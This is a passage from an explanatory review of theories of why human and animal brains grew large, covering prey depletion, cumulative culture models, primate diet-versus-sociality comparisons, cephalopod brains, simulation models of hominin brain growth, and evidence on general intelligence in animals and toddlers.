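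Ben-Dor and Barkai's own proposal is that hominins faced an ecological problem that got harder as their hunting improved. They suggest that hominins preferred the largest prey, which breed too slowly to recover quickly from hunting. As those animals became scarce, later generations had to catch smaller, faster ones that provided less food for the effort. That favoured better weapons, more cooperation and larger brains, which made hunters more efficient and depleted the prey further.

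If they are right, a challenge can escalate without rivals who are also evolving. Their argument depends on hominins having been a main cause of the decline in prey size, but the effect of hominins is hard to separate from that of climate. At Olorgesailie in Kenya, between about 400,000 and 320,000 years ago, climate became more variable, about 85% of the mammal community changed, and a new kind of stone toolkit replaced the old one. Both explanations fit these events. Sites where prey shrank without a rise in climate variability, or the reverse, would be better tests.

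### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

Humphrey thought termite fishing depended on knowledge rather than intellect. Proponents of cultural accounts start from similar observations, but they think that learning and storing so much practical knowledge is itself a good use for a large brain.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe to eat. Skipping some of the steps can leave too little cyanide to taste but enough to cause serious harm over the years. Clever individuals who trusted their own judgement could therefore do worse than those who copied the whole procedure. Richerson and Boyd argue that cumulative culture, in which many people of fairly modest intelligence each invent a little and choose what to copy, can over generations produce techniques that no genius could invent alone.

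Cumulative culture needs many people to learn from. Young chimpanzees learn almost entirely from their mothers how to get food. Richerson and Boyd report that Hadza and Ache men see about 300 other men making tools in their lifetimes, while a male chimpanzee interacts with only about 20 other males. Learners who can compare many techniques are more likely to find a good one. The psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasises the cooperation behind such learning. People can share a goal and focus on the same thing together, which makes it easier to teach and to copy accurately.

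Culture requires a large brain, and it may also have supplied the energy for one. A large brain slows reproduction, and beyond some size a species would have too few young to replace itself. Human mothers avoid this limit because fathers, grandmothers and others help feed their children, using techniques they learned from other people. Kaplan and colleagues found an average of 41 months between births among hunter-gatherers when the first child survives, compared with 67 among chimpanzees, even though human children stay dependent for much longer.

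Richerson and Boyd accept a role for climate too. New techniques can spread through a population much faster than new genes can, so culture is especially useful when conditions vary. They suggest that the increasingly variable climates of the last two and a half million years explain why culture appeared so late despite being so useful.

### A model of brains that grow by learning

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) presents a mathematical model and simulation of the idea that brains grew to acquire, store and manage useful knowledge. The model assumes that larger brains reduce an animal's fitness because they use more energy, take longer to develop and are harder to give birth to. It also assumes that larger brains can hold more knowledge, and that knowledge raises fitness by helping an animal survive or have more offspring.

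The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals. Each learns either alone or from its parent, and may then learn more, either alone or from other members of the parents' generation. One in ten moves to another group. For an individual with no knowledge, the risk of dying before reproducing is 1% with a brain of size 10, 25% at size 50 and 100% at size 100. Knowledge reduces the risk, by more in some environments than in others. Brain size and the tendency to copy others are inherited and can mutate. The researchers ran the simulation for 200,000 generations, equivalent to five or six million years of human evolution.

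Under most settings of the simulation, animals ended up learning mainly by themselves. Most of these species kept small brains, but some evolved large ones where knowledge brought enough food. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) call this path to large brains the asocial brain hypothesis and have tested it on octopuses, squid and cuttlefish in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*. Under fewer settings, animals came to learn mainly from others. Knowledge then supported larger groups, which held more knowledge to copy, and both favoured larger brains.

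The process ran away only under a narrow range of settings. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a species as having cumulative culture if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of learning as much alone as the average member knew. Accurate copying mattered most. If nobody added anything new, 35% of the original knowledge would remain after ten generations when each generation copied 90% of what the last one knew, but about 90% would remain when each copied 99%, so even small improvements could build up. In simulations that began with animals that already copied one another, the process ran away under a wide range of other conditions once accuracy passed 85%. In those that began with solitary learners, accuracy had to be close to 100%, partly because the researchers had deliberately put copying at a disadvantage.

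The ancestors also had to learn well enough alone to have knowledge worth copying, but not so well that copying was pointless. The environment had to reward knowledge well, but the most knowledgeable individuals had to have only slightly more offspring than the rest. When they had many more, populations quickly evolved large brains through solitary learning, lost the variation that might have led to copying, and often died out.

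That last condition separates this account from the social arms race. Competition for mates drove the race in Gavrilets and Vose's model, but in the cultural model, strong competition for mates makes the runaway less likely. In an arms race, nobody wins more contests once everyone has become more skilled. But when one member of a group finds a better way to dig roots, everyone who copies it can eat more, and the extra food can support larger brains. Other people are still part of the environment that selects for intelligence, but in the cultural model a clever neighbour is mostly an advantage.

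*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* treats these as the two main theories that could explain such rapid, self-reinforcing change. The theories overlap, since the knowledge in the cultural model could include ways of deceiving rivals. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that the males in Gavrilets and Vose's simulation also learned strategies from one another, so it could equally count as a model of culture. They also suggest that rivalry may have made human ancestors better at understanding other minds, which later helped them copy accurately. *Runaway brain-culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* extends the cultural explanation to any skill that is mentally demanding, requires accurate copying and helps its owner reproduce.

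This flexibility makes the theory harder to test. Ben-Dor and Barkai object that knowledge accumulates only while a population gains it faster than it loses it, which depends on how large and well connected the population is. The theory doesn't explain why those conditions should have held for two million years. Archaeologists also judge both how much ancient people knew and how intelligent they were mainly from their tools.

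The larger gap for general intelligence is that the model represents all knowledge as a single number. A brain that stores a thousand recipes is not necessarily good at problems it has no recipe for. Muthukrishna and colleagues assume that a larger brain is also better at learning alone, even if it grew because of copying. This assumption is plausible, but their simulation can't show that it is true.

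### Several conditions at once

If runaway culture required all these conditions together, no single pressure was enough to make humans intelligent. *The origins of human cumulative culture* offers a related explanation based on how hunter-gatherers live. They form pair bonds, recognise relatives in many camps, often move between camps, have little hierarchy and cooperate with non-relatives. Together, these traits created wide networks in which accurate copying, teaching and specialisation could evolve.

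Other possible causes of human intelligence concern the body and the family. Kaplan and Robson trace skilful hands and good colour vision to the common ancestors of monkeys and apes, about 35 million years ago, long before hominins made tools. A flexible voice lets a teacher describe a danger the pupil has never seen. Sexual selection could have added to the advantages of intelligence if people preferred clever or inventive partners. Long parental care gives children food and time to learn.

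If all of these conditions had to coincide, species with only some of them should be fairly common and should have stopped well short of human abilities. Australopiths, for example, walked upright, which left their hands free, but for some two million years their brains stayed only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. Octopuses have large brains and dexterous arms, but many live short, solitary lives and die after breeding once, so they have little chance to pass on what they learn. Rapid brain growth should also have begun when the last condition was met, however long the others had been in place.

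Such accounts also predict that human-like intelligence should be rare. If it needed six independent conditions, each found in one lineage in ten, only one lineage in a million would have them all. But some of the conditions probably helped to bring about others, which would make the combination more likely than that. For example, large prey is worth sharing, and sharing food lowers death rates, which favours longer childhoods. Pair bonds let children learn from their father's relatives as well as their mother's.

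Ben-Dor and Barkai prefer a single growing problem as the explanation, since anyone who proposes several separate causes must also explain why they acted together. The rarity of human abilities can't settle whether there was one cause or several, because a single very improbable step would also leave only one species with them. Dates are a better test, because if brains grew rapidly in a lineage that lacked accurate copying or long childhoods, the missing condition wasn't necessary for that growth. Bones and teeth can help date the change in childhood, but accurate copying leaves traces only in what people made.

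## What species comparisons and models of brain growth show

Researchers have mostly tested these accounts by comparing living species to see whether brain size follows social life, diet or habitat. Most studies measure brain size relative to body size. Researchers also use family trees to correct for shared ancestry. If ten species of leaf-eating monkey inherited small brains from one ancestor, they count for little more than a single case.

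### Diet against group size

For two decades, the social brain hypothesis was the usual explanation of why some primates have larger brains than others. DeCasien's *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* describes how doubts arose. One study had found the largest brains in monogamous primates, while another had found them in species where several males and several females mate with one another. Both research teams claimed that their results supported the hypothesis.

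In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) compared more than 140 primate species. That was over three times as many as in previous studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). The researchers sorted the species by diet (leaves, fruit, both, or a diet that included animals) and measured social life by group size, social system and mating system. After correcting for body size and ancestry, they found that diet predicted brain size and none of the social measures did. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters.

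DeCasien suggests two reasons why fruit eaters tend to have larger brains than leaf eaters. Living on fruit may take more intelligence, because fruit ripens in scattered places at different times and animals often have to get through a skin to eat it. Fruit also provides more energy, which helps an animal support a large brain. But as with cooking, the extra energy doesn't explain why a larger brain was useful. It could still have been useful for social life.

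Shultz and Dunbar (2022) defended the social brain hypothesis in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, calling DeCasien's diet data problematic because the categories were inconsistent and disagreed with other published data. Their more important objection is to the correction for body size. Studies that make this correction compare how large species' brains are for their bodies, rather than how much processing power they have, and the differences may depend mainly on how a species gets the energy to grow a brain. Relative brain size can also change because the body changes. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* identifies temperature as a major predictor of body size in fossil *Homo* over the last million years, so a colder climate could alter relative brain size without any change in the brain.

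Shultz and Dunbar collected 44 published analyses of primate brains and counted how often each brain measure was associated with social or ecological traits. One common measure is the neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain.

| Measure of the brain | Analyses that found a link with social traits | Analyses that found a link with ecological traits |
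|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, not corrected for body size | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Volume of the neocortex or its parts | 4 of 6 | None available |
| Neocortex ratio | 6 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Brain size relative to body size | 7 of 15 | Leaf eating 6 of 7 (smaller brains), share of fruit in the diet 1 of 2, home range 1 of 5 |

If this pattern is right, much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Social life correlates with total brain or neocortex size, and diet with brain size relative to body size. Shultz and Dunbar have some evidence that total size matters more for intelligence. Performance on cognitive tasks, innovation and cultural behaviour was associated with total brain size in 8 of 9 analyses, but with relative brain size in only 3.

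The number 44 overstates the support, since several of the comparisons in the table depend on only a few analyses. Shultz and Dunbar also had to combine p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no relationship, not how strong the relationship is. They acknowledge that researchers may have left out negative results and that many of the analyses reuse data from the same brains. Without a correction for body size, any trait more common in large species will also tend to correlate with brain size.

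Shultz and Dunbar recorded which of 11 behaviours occur in 68 genera of primates. A single statistical factor accounted for 52% of the variation. It combined tool use, innovation and extracting hidden food with deception, alliances and the policing of other animals' fights. Genera that scored high on this factor tended to live in larger groups but did not have noticeably broader diets, which favours the social account. But group size explained only about 15% of the variation in the scores. And if the same primates tend to be good at both social and practical problems, we can't tell from their abilities alone which kind of problem selected for them.

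### Why studies of the same animals disagree

Statistical methods account for some of the conflict. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, point out that the usual method treats adaptation as instant. A monkey whose ancestors began eating leaves only recently may still have the brain of a fruit eater, and counting it as an ordinary leaf eater makes the difference between diets harder to detect. They also warn against treating a result that isn't statistically significant as proof of no effect, a mistake that is easy to make with DeCasien's finding on sociality.

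Their own analysis covered 128 primate species and estimated how fast brains adapt and in which direction. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation in brain size that body size did not. Brains tended to become smaller in lineages that switched to eating leaves and larger in those that switched to more complex social systems. However, larger groups were associated with slightly smaller brains, a result that came from lemurs and their relatives.

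Grabowski and colleagues therefore read the diet evidence differently from DeCasien. Leaf eaters need big guts, which may leave less energy for the brain, so their brains may have shrunk, and fruit need not have enlarged any primate's brain. One weakness of the analysis is that few species live under some of the combinations of diet and mating system. Another is that the estimated time for a brain to evolve halfway to its best size was more than twice as long as the whole history of primates. The method is better at showing which way selection pushes brain size than where it would settle.

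Other recent studies also relate primate brain size to both ecology and social life. *Why big brains?* compares primates with carnivores. Diet appears in all the best statistical models for primates, but whole-brain size is also associated with two measures of sociality. In carnivores, brain size seems to follow ecology. In *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates*, Bouret, Paradis and colleagues measured brain scans from 16 species. Body mass, the distance a species travels each day and its population density best explained the size of the brain. They used travel as an index of how hard food is to find, and density as an index of social life. When they repeated the analysis 16 times, leaving out a different species each time, the effect of travel lost statistical significance once and the effect of density four times.

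Bouret and colleagues found that the volume of the frontal pole, which is involved in monitoring one's own thoughts, was much more sensitive to population density than that of a neighbouring region involved in working memory. That makes sense if keeping track of other minds and of one's own draws on the same ability. But the volumes of the two regions and of the whole brain were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.99. Once the researchers allowed for whole-brain size, neither travel nor density had a significant effect on the frontal pole.

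The usual correction for body size may also be wrong. It assumes that brain and body mass fall along a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales, but Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, found that the line for mammals is curved. Large species can therefore appear to have small brains for their bodies only because researchers compared them with a straight line. Venditti and colleagues conclude that earlier findings about relative brain size need to be re-examined. Most of the evidence for diet comes from such findings.

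### Outside the primates

The broadest support for the social hypothesis comes from *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 584 measured effects from 103 studies of animals in 17 orders. Some studies compared species, some compared individuals within a species, and others looked at development. All three kinds supported the hypothesis. The effects were about as strong in captivity as in the wild. They were also about as strong in studies of performance as in studies of brains, which matters because performance on a task is closer to intelligence than brain size is.

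Speechley and colleagues, however, tested the predictions of the social hypothesis without comparing the effects of social life with those of diet or habitat, so their result is consistent with ecology mattering just as much. Learning could also explain the results of the studies of development. An animal that grows up in a large group may become better at solving problems because it has more to learn from its companions, even if group life never selected for larger brains. Basava and colleagues note that nearly all the studies concerned primates, other mammals and birds, with insects as the only invertebrates. Even among primates, according to Shultz and Dunbar, researchers have given standard cognitive tests to fewer than two dozen of some 250 species and know little about how performance on these tests relates to finding food in the wild.

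Basava and colleagues also list exceptions to the overall average. Birds that live in groups of 5 to 30 seem to have larger brains than both solitary birds and birds in large flocks. In carnivores, the link between social life and brain size probably came from the dog family alone. Solitary species of African mole-rat have larger brains and more neurons than social ones, and solitary reptiles have larger brains than social reptiles.

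Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, which are mostly solitary, are a harder test because their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago. Basava and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and read 3,933 papers to assemble data on all 79 species with comparable measurements of adult brains. Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains for their body length than open-water species. This difference was about two-thirds as large as the difference in brain size associated with one standard deviation of body length. Species found in shallower water also had larger brains. The seafloor and shallow water tend to have more food and a greater variety of animals.

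Cephalopod species that swim in schools had, if anything, smaller brains than solitary ones, though the data were also consistent with no difference. The result was similar among squid and cuttlefish alone, so it was not due to including the solitary octopuses.

The sample covers about a tenth of the known species, most of them represented by one measured animal. Habitat is also only a rough measure of how much food an animal can get by being clever. The result for schools is weaker evidence against the social brain hypothesis than it seems, since a school of squid may be no better a test of it than a winter flock of finches. The solitary species are stronger evidence against it. If octopuses could evolve some of the largest brains of any invertebrate for their body size, then a complex social life isn't necessary for a large brain. It might still be necessary for general intelligence, because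 octopuses solve problems and use tools but have a far narrower range of abilities than humans.

### Which came first

These comparisons all produce correlations, which don't show what caused what. Basava and colleagues give three possible explanations for their result: rich habitats may select for larger brains, larger brains may allow animals to move into rich habitats, or the habitat may favour some other trait that evolves together with the brain. Group size has the same problem, because primates might have evolved larger brains for another reason and then been able to hold larger groups together. Adding more species wouldn't solve this, since living species show only how each lineage has turned out so far, not the order in which its traits changed. Even if a cause were proven in monkeys, it might not be the cause in humans.

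Shultz and Dunbar infer from the primate family tree that larger brains first helped primates live in groups and later helped them find food. Stable groups appeared when primates shifted from being active at night to being active by day, whereas tool use and extractive foraging occur in only a few lineages and are mostly recent. But fruit eaters also have to remember where and when trees bear fruit, and that kind of foraging could be much older than tool use.

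Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, used 31 pairs of related primates to test the brain lag hypothesis, which holds that species evolve larger bodies first and their brains catch up later. If so, the larger-bodied member of a recently separated pair should have a small brain for its body, and in older pairs the gap should have closed. Deaner and Nunn had found no such pattern in these pairs, but Dunbar found it using newer, genetic dates for when the species separated. In monkeys and apes, brains then kept growing past the size expected for the body.

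Dunbar also found that differences in relative brain size correlated with differences in group size, at 0.61, and with the amount of fruit in the diet. He tested six possible causal orders for group size, brain size and body size, and only the order from larger groups to larger brains to larger bodies was statistically significant. In his account, the danger from predators favoured larger groups, which required larger brains to keep together, and fruit supplied the energy.

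This evidence is weaker than it looks. The simple trend explained only about 20% of the variation among the pairs. Dunbar got a much closer fit by sorting the pairs into five clusters by their distance from a trend line, then drawing a separate line through each cluster with enough members. But points at similar distances from one line will always lie close to another line parallel to it, so the closer fit doesn't show that the clusters are real. His test of causal order also relies on correlations between living species, and its result, that body size changes last, fits poorly with the lag, in which body size changes first.

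Fossils can show when brains grew. Dunbar compared extinct hominins with chimpanzees and found that australopiths fit the trend for one of his clusters of living primates, while *Homo* rises steeply above it from about 2.5 million years ago. But group size can't be measured from skulls, so this comparison can't show whether larger groups came before larger brains.

### A model that grows a brain

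In a simulation, researchers can change one condition and leave the rest alone. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) simulates how a brain grows during life and how that growth evolves. Unlike the earlier models of social competition and culture, its model predicts brain and body sizes in kilograms.

The simulated population consists of females that clone themselves. Each female's energy budget depends on her body size and her skill at getting food. Her genes determine how she divides the energy available for growth among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body at each age. The model uses measured values for the energy needed to maintain tissue, which are 313 megajoules a year for a kilogram of brain and 30 for a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. At that rate, a 1.3 kg brain uses about 270 kilocalories a day.

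Part of the brain's energy goes into learning skills and remembering them. A female stops becoming more skilled when all of that energy goes into keeping what she already knows. Her skill as an adult is then

skill = ½ × 313 × brain mass / 50

where ½ is the assumed share of the brain's energy that goes into skills, and 50 is the number of megajoules it takes to retain one terabyte of skill for a year. A brain of 0.6 kg can therefore hold about 2 terabytes and a brain of 1.3 kg about 4. The terabytes depend on a rough estimate of what memory costs, but in this model doubling an adult's skill always requires doubling her brain.

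Females use their skills to get energy, and they face four kinds of challenge:

- ecological challenges, such as foraging alone;
- cooperative challenges, such as foraging with a partner of the same age;
- competition between individuals, in which one tries to outwit another;
- competition between groups, in which two partners try to outwit another pair.

González-Forero started with a simulated population whose brains and bodies were about australopith size, changed the mix of challenges and the benefits of learning, and let the population evolve. The mix that best reproduces *Homo sapiens* is 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. Under these conditions, adult brain mass rises from about 0.6 kg to about 1.3 kg. For Neanderthals, the best mix is 80% ecological and 20% cooperative.

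Cooperation makes brains smaller in the model because partners can rely on each other's skills. A female with a slightly smaller brain saves energy, and her partner's skill makes up for part of what she loses, an advantage she would not have if she foraged alone. Her partner has the same incentive, so brains get smaller over the generations.

Competition sets off arms races in brain size, as Humphrey and Alexander expected. But the races don't end in stable populations with human-sized brains and bodies, because large brains use too much energy. The race went much further in Gavrilets and Vose's simulation, where large brains were only mildly harmful to survival.

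For human-sized brains to evolve in the model, the benefits of learning also have to fall off slowly. In every version, each further gain in skill brings in less extra energy than the one before. If these energy gains shrink quickly, as they did in nut-cracking, a moderately skilled adult gains little by learning more, and a larger brain doesn't bring in enough extra energy to support itself. Culture could make the gains shrink slowly, because in a population with a lot of accumulated knowledge even an expert has useful things left to learn. To match the fossils, the change from quickly to slowly shrinking gains has to come after *Homo erectus* and before *Homo heidelbergensis*, a later, larger-brained species. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that this timing agrees with stone-tool evidence for when cumulative culture began. But the model doesn't include culture, so the link to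 culture is an interpretation of the result.

In the model, selection never acts directly on brain size. Everyone has the same chance of survival, and fertility depends only on the number of ovarian follicles close to releasing an egg. Larger brains evolve because, under the right conditions, the genes that enlarge the brain also produce more of these follicles later in life, presumably because skilled adults have more energy to spend. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the size of the human brain a by-product of selection for fertility.

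The model has no direct selection on the brain because of its assumptions about survival and fertility, as they acknowledge. The brain is still useful in the model, because it stores the skills that bring in food. By the same standard, good eyesight would be a by-product if it helped animals only to find the food they needed for having young. Conditions of life still matter in the model, since brains grew to human size only when ecological challenges became more common and the benefits of learning fell off slowly.

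### Testing the model

The model has 26 parameters, which gives it a lot of freedom to fit the data. Twelve of them, including the energy costs of tissue and the death rate, came from measurements. Researchers set several others by hand, in some cases adjusting the value until simulated growth roughly matched real growth. They found the mix of challenges by searching for the values that best reproduced real adult brain and body sizes. The model's match with the adult size of *Homo sapiens* doesn't test the 60% figure, because the researchers chose that figure to produce the match.

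The course of evolution is a better test, since nobody adjusted the model to match it. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles assume, only for illustration, that a mutation takes 11,500 years to spread through the population. On that assumption, the simulated *Homo sapiens* reaches its modern size in about 2.8 million years, roughly the age of the genus. The simulated Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* reach their sizes much too fast. For *Homo habilis*, brain size swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling at the right value, and the path for *Homo ergaster*, an early African relative of *Homo erectus*, is also unrealistic. The swings probably arise because the simulation changes the conditions all at once, and the simulated bodies respond more strongly than real ones would.

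The model does better on brain growth in childhood. Its larger-brained species take longer to reach adult brain size, from 2–3 years in *Homo habilis* to 7–8 in *Homo erectus* and over 12 in modern humans. Recent scans show human brain size peaking at about age 12. But some of the model's hand-set values came from fitting human growth, so this match is less impressive than it seems, and there is little fossil evidence for the other two species' figures.

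There is almost no direct evidence about how hominins divided their time among the four kinds of challenge. Some of the model's implications are also odd. It implies that early hominins got most of their food by cooperating and later ones got most of it by themselves, but cooperation in getting food varies a good deal among living chimpanzees. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles suggest that strong seasons in Europe and Asia could explain why Neanderthals and Asian *Homo erectus* faced more ecological problems, but they know of no data that would settle it.

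The case against social competition is also narrower than a figure of 0% suggests. The model's population has no males, so nobody competes for mates, which was the sole driver in Gavrilets and Vose's simulation. Survival doesn't depend on skill, so losing a war or outwitting a predator doesn't affect who lives. Rivals compete only for energy, and alliances never have more than two members. González-Forero's result therefore counts against the idea that outwitting others for food produced the human brain, but it provides little evidence about the shifting coalitions that Flinn and colleagues had in mind.

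Starting conditions also matter. In the model, the same conditions that produce *Homo sapiens* from large-bodied ancestors can cause small-bodied ancestors to lose most of their brain. If real evolution works like this, even recreating the exact pressures on human ancestors would not produce human-like intelligence in every species.

A fairer test would compare a model of coalitions or of competition for mates with the same fossils and growth curves. This is now practical because a run that once took three or four days takes three or four minutes. Such a model would also have to distinguish kinds of skill, because González-Forero's model and the cultural model both represent everything a brain has learned as a single amount.

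## Why one kind of pressure might produce general ability

An animal's skills can improve separately, so it can become very good at judging rivals without getting any better at finding food. Even if social competition enlarged the human brain, that alone wouldn't explain why people can repair engines or prove theorems. Something must have turned pressure to solve one kind of problem into an ability to solve many.

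### Three readings of Humphrey

*Celebrating the Continued Importance of “Machiavellian Intelligence” Thirty Years On* (Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell, 2018) describes three hypotheses that Whiten and Byrne drew from Humphrey's essay. Animals in complex societies may have evolved specific adaptations for dealing with one another, such as the ability to recognise faces. Group life may have made them better at social thinking in general, so that a monkey could work out an alliance it had never seen before. Or group life may have selected for greater general intelligence, which would also help the monkey with an unfamiliar latch. According to the paper, general intelligence has attracted most of the interest, and researchers have done remarkably little to test any of the hypotheses formally. A correlation between group size and brain size can't show which hypothesis is right, because it could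 arise under any of the three.

Social pressure could plausibly produce general ability. Byrne argues that most complex social behaviour in animals requires only good perception, memory and fast learning. A monkey that deceives others, for example, has probably noticed a lucky coincidence and learned from it within a few attempts. Fast learning also helps animals get food. According to *The correlated evolution of social competence and social cognition* (2020), selection for social skill produces general abilities when social and non-social tasks rely on the same underlying processes, and specialised abilities when they don't.

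Byrne suspects that in great apes the demands of feeding improved social understanding, rather than the other way around. Apes don't live in larger groups than many monkeys do, but they are better at getting and preparing food, often using long sequences of actions in which each hand does a different job. He thinks apes can break down what they see others doing into its parts, which lets them copy a technique and also gives them a rough understanding of what other apes are up to.

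Social life can evidently improve social thinking without improving the ability to solve other kinds of problems. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, note that hyenas match the larger monkeys and apes in social ability, but there is no evidence that they are especially clever at anything else. Marmosets and tamarins do better than capuchins and squirrel monkeys on social tasks but worse on physical ones.

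### Specialised abilities or a general one

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argue that the human mind contains many specialised abilities. When a problem recurs for many generations, selection favours a dedicated solution that works quickly and needs little learning. General reasoning is slower. An animal that considered ten possible actions at each of six steps would have to compare a million sequences, which could take too long if a predator were approaching. It would also have to work out which things around it mattered.

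Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. But when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the child. Cosmides and Tooby attribute the improvement to a specialised ability to detect cheats. However, the beer rule is also more familiar, and the two versions may not pose the same problem, since the beer rule governs what people may do while the card rule is a statement that could be false.

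A mind made only of specialised abilities would have trouble with anything new. In 2004 the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that general intelligence is itself a specialised adaptation, which evolved for rare, novel problems such as a fire started by lightning. If so, more intelligent people should have an advantage only with problems that are evolutionarily new. But Burkart and her co-authors cite evidence that general intelligence also predicts how well people reason about matters that would have been familiar to their ancestors. The proposal also has a conceptual difficulty, because novel problems have little in common except that no existing ability solves them, and an adaptation that could handle them all would be general in every useful sense.

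Burkart and colleagues think that general ability evolved alongside specialised ones, and they ask in which species its benefits could outweigh its demands. Insects and fish manage some sophisticated skills with very little brain tissue. General ability seems to need much more, and it is useful only if the animal goes on to learn something that helps it survive. A young animal exploring alone may never find the right technique. Watching adults shows it what is worth attending to, and the adults it copies have at least survived. Learning from others therefore makes general ability more likely to be worth the extra brain tissue. Social learning also takes practice, so selection for it should improve individual learning too.

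This would explain how one kind of pressure could produce general ability. It also gives a reason why brains that grew because of copying are better at learning alone, which was only an assumption in the cultural brain model. It gives the main role to experienced companions rather than rivals.

### What a common factor is

Most of the evidence for general ability in animals comes from giving the same individuals several different tests. If animals that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, researchers can summarise much of the variation with a single number for each individual. They call this number a common factor, or *g*.

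Suppose a hundred monkeys take four tests. If each test depends on a separate ability, the scores are uncorrelated, and no single number per monkey can account for more than 25% of the variation. Now suppose each score is the sum of two parts, one that is the same on all four tests for a given monkey and one that affects only that test. If the second part has four times the variance of the first, any two tests have a correlation of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the best single number accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.2)/4, or 40%, of the variation.

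Researchers find about the same share in people, and Burkart and colleagues report 30–40% for rodents, mostly mice. This figure overstates how much the tests have in common. In the example, 80% of the variation in each score is unrelated to the shared part. The share also depends on the number of tests, since ten tests with the same correlation of 0.2 would give only 28%.

The shared part may be something other than an ability to solve problems. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch, in a comment published with Burkart's article, expect most animal species to have a common factor whether or not they have general intelligence. Harmful mutations often damage several things at once, so a monkey with many of them may do badly on all four tests even if each test relies on a separate specialised ability. *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues,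 2017) calls general intelligence a statistical abstraction rather than a trait, and rejects conclusions about how minds evolved that are based on it. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* suggests that tests meant to measure different abilities may all depend on a single process, such as learning which things go together.

Mice with high factor scores have better selective attention and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They search complex mazes more efficiently and are better at working out what a new item means by ruling out the alternatives. One study measured 43 mice in 21 other ways and found that fear, general activity and physical fitness did not account for the factor. Training working memory raised factor scores. These results make it more likely that the factor reflects real mental abilities, but by 2017 hardly anyone had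 made the same checks in individual primates.

Comparisons between species show a similar pattern. Like Shultz and Dunbar's comparison of primate genera, a study of 62 primate species found a single factor behind both practical and social behaviours, one that captured 65% of the variation. If each species had evolved its own set of unrelated skills, we would have no reason to expect the same species to lead in all of them. Arden and Zietsch reply that a larger or better-connected brain could improve many separate abilities at once. One kind of pressure could then still have wide effects, provided that selection for social skill enlarged the whole brain and not just one region.

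Wild Australian magpies provide more direct evidence of a link between social life and general performance. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 2018) describes four tests given to birds from 14 groups of three to 12 members. The tests covered self-control, learning an association, reversing it when the rule changed, and remembering locations. None of the tests was social, but scores on all four were correlated, and birds from larger groups did better. Differences in food intake, body size or fear of new objects did not explain the result. The researchers also tested young birds 100, 200 and 300 days after they left the nest, and the effect of group size appeared only as the birds grew older. Learning during life could therefore explain the result without selection for intelligence.

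A common factor measures only differences between individuals, so it can't show how capable a species is. If all members of a species had the same high abilities, the species would have no common factor. Mice have a common factor too, so having one can't explain why humans can do mathematics but mice can't.

### Toddlers and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 children aged about two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on 16 tasks. Ten tasks were physical, such as remembering where a reward was, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. The other six were social, and included learning by watching someone, following a gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. The apes were 3 to 21 years old and the tests took five hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’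 gives toddlers advantage over chimps*.

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than the orangutans. On the social tasks, the children did better than both ape species. Herrmann and colleagues took this as support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis, according to which humans differ from other apes mainly in social skills that appear early and allow children to take part in a culture and learn from it. The result fits the view that human evolution favoured better social thinking in particular, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bigger brain makes humans better at everything from the start.

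The experiment doesn't show that social skills later produce general ability. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems, and years of learning from other people could explain why, but the experiment tested children at only one age. Children's brains also have years of growth left at that age, so some skills at physical problems may simply mature later. Another weakness is that humans gave the social tasks, so only the children were dealing with their own species.

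Later analyses disagreed about whether the abilities share a common factor. In 2010 Herrmann's team reanalysed 15 of the tasks and found no common factor in either species. The children's scores fell into spatial, physical and social groups, while the chimpanzees' scores fell into a spatial group and one that mixed physical and social tasks. In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 of the tasks to 99 other chimpanzees and found a common factor. Genetic differences accounted for about 53% of the variation in it, and the results held up when the team retested 86 of the animals two years later. Whether a common factor emerges seems to depend heavily on the statistical method. Burkart and colleagues note that one standard way of analysing Hopkins's data appears to show no common factor, while another shows a clear one.

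### The hard case of mathematics

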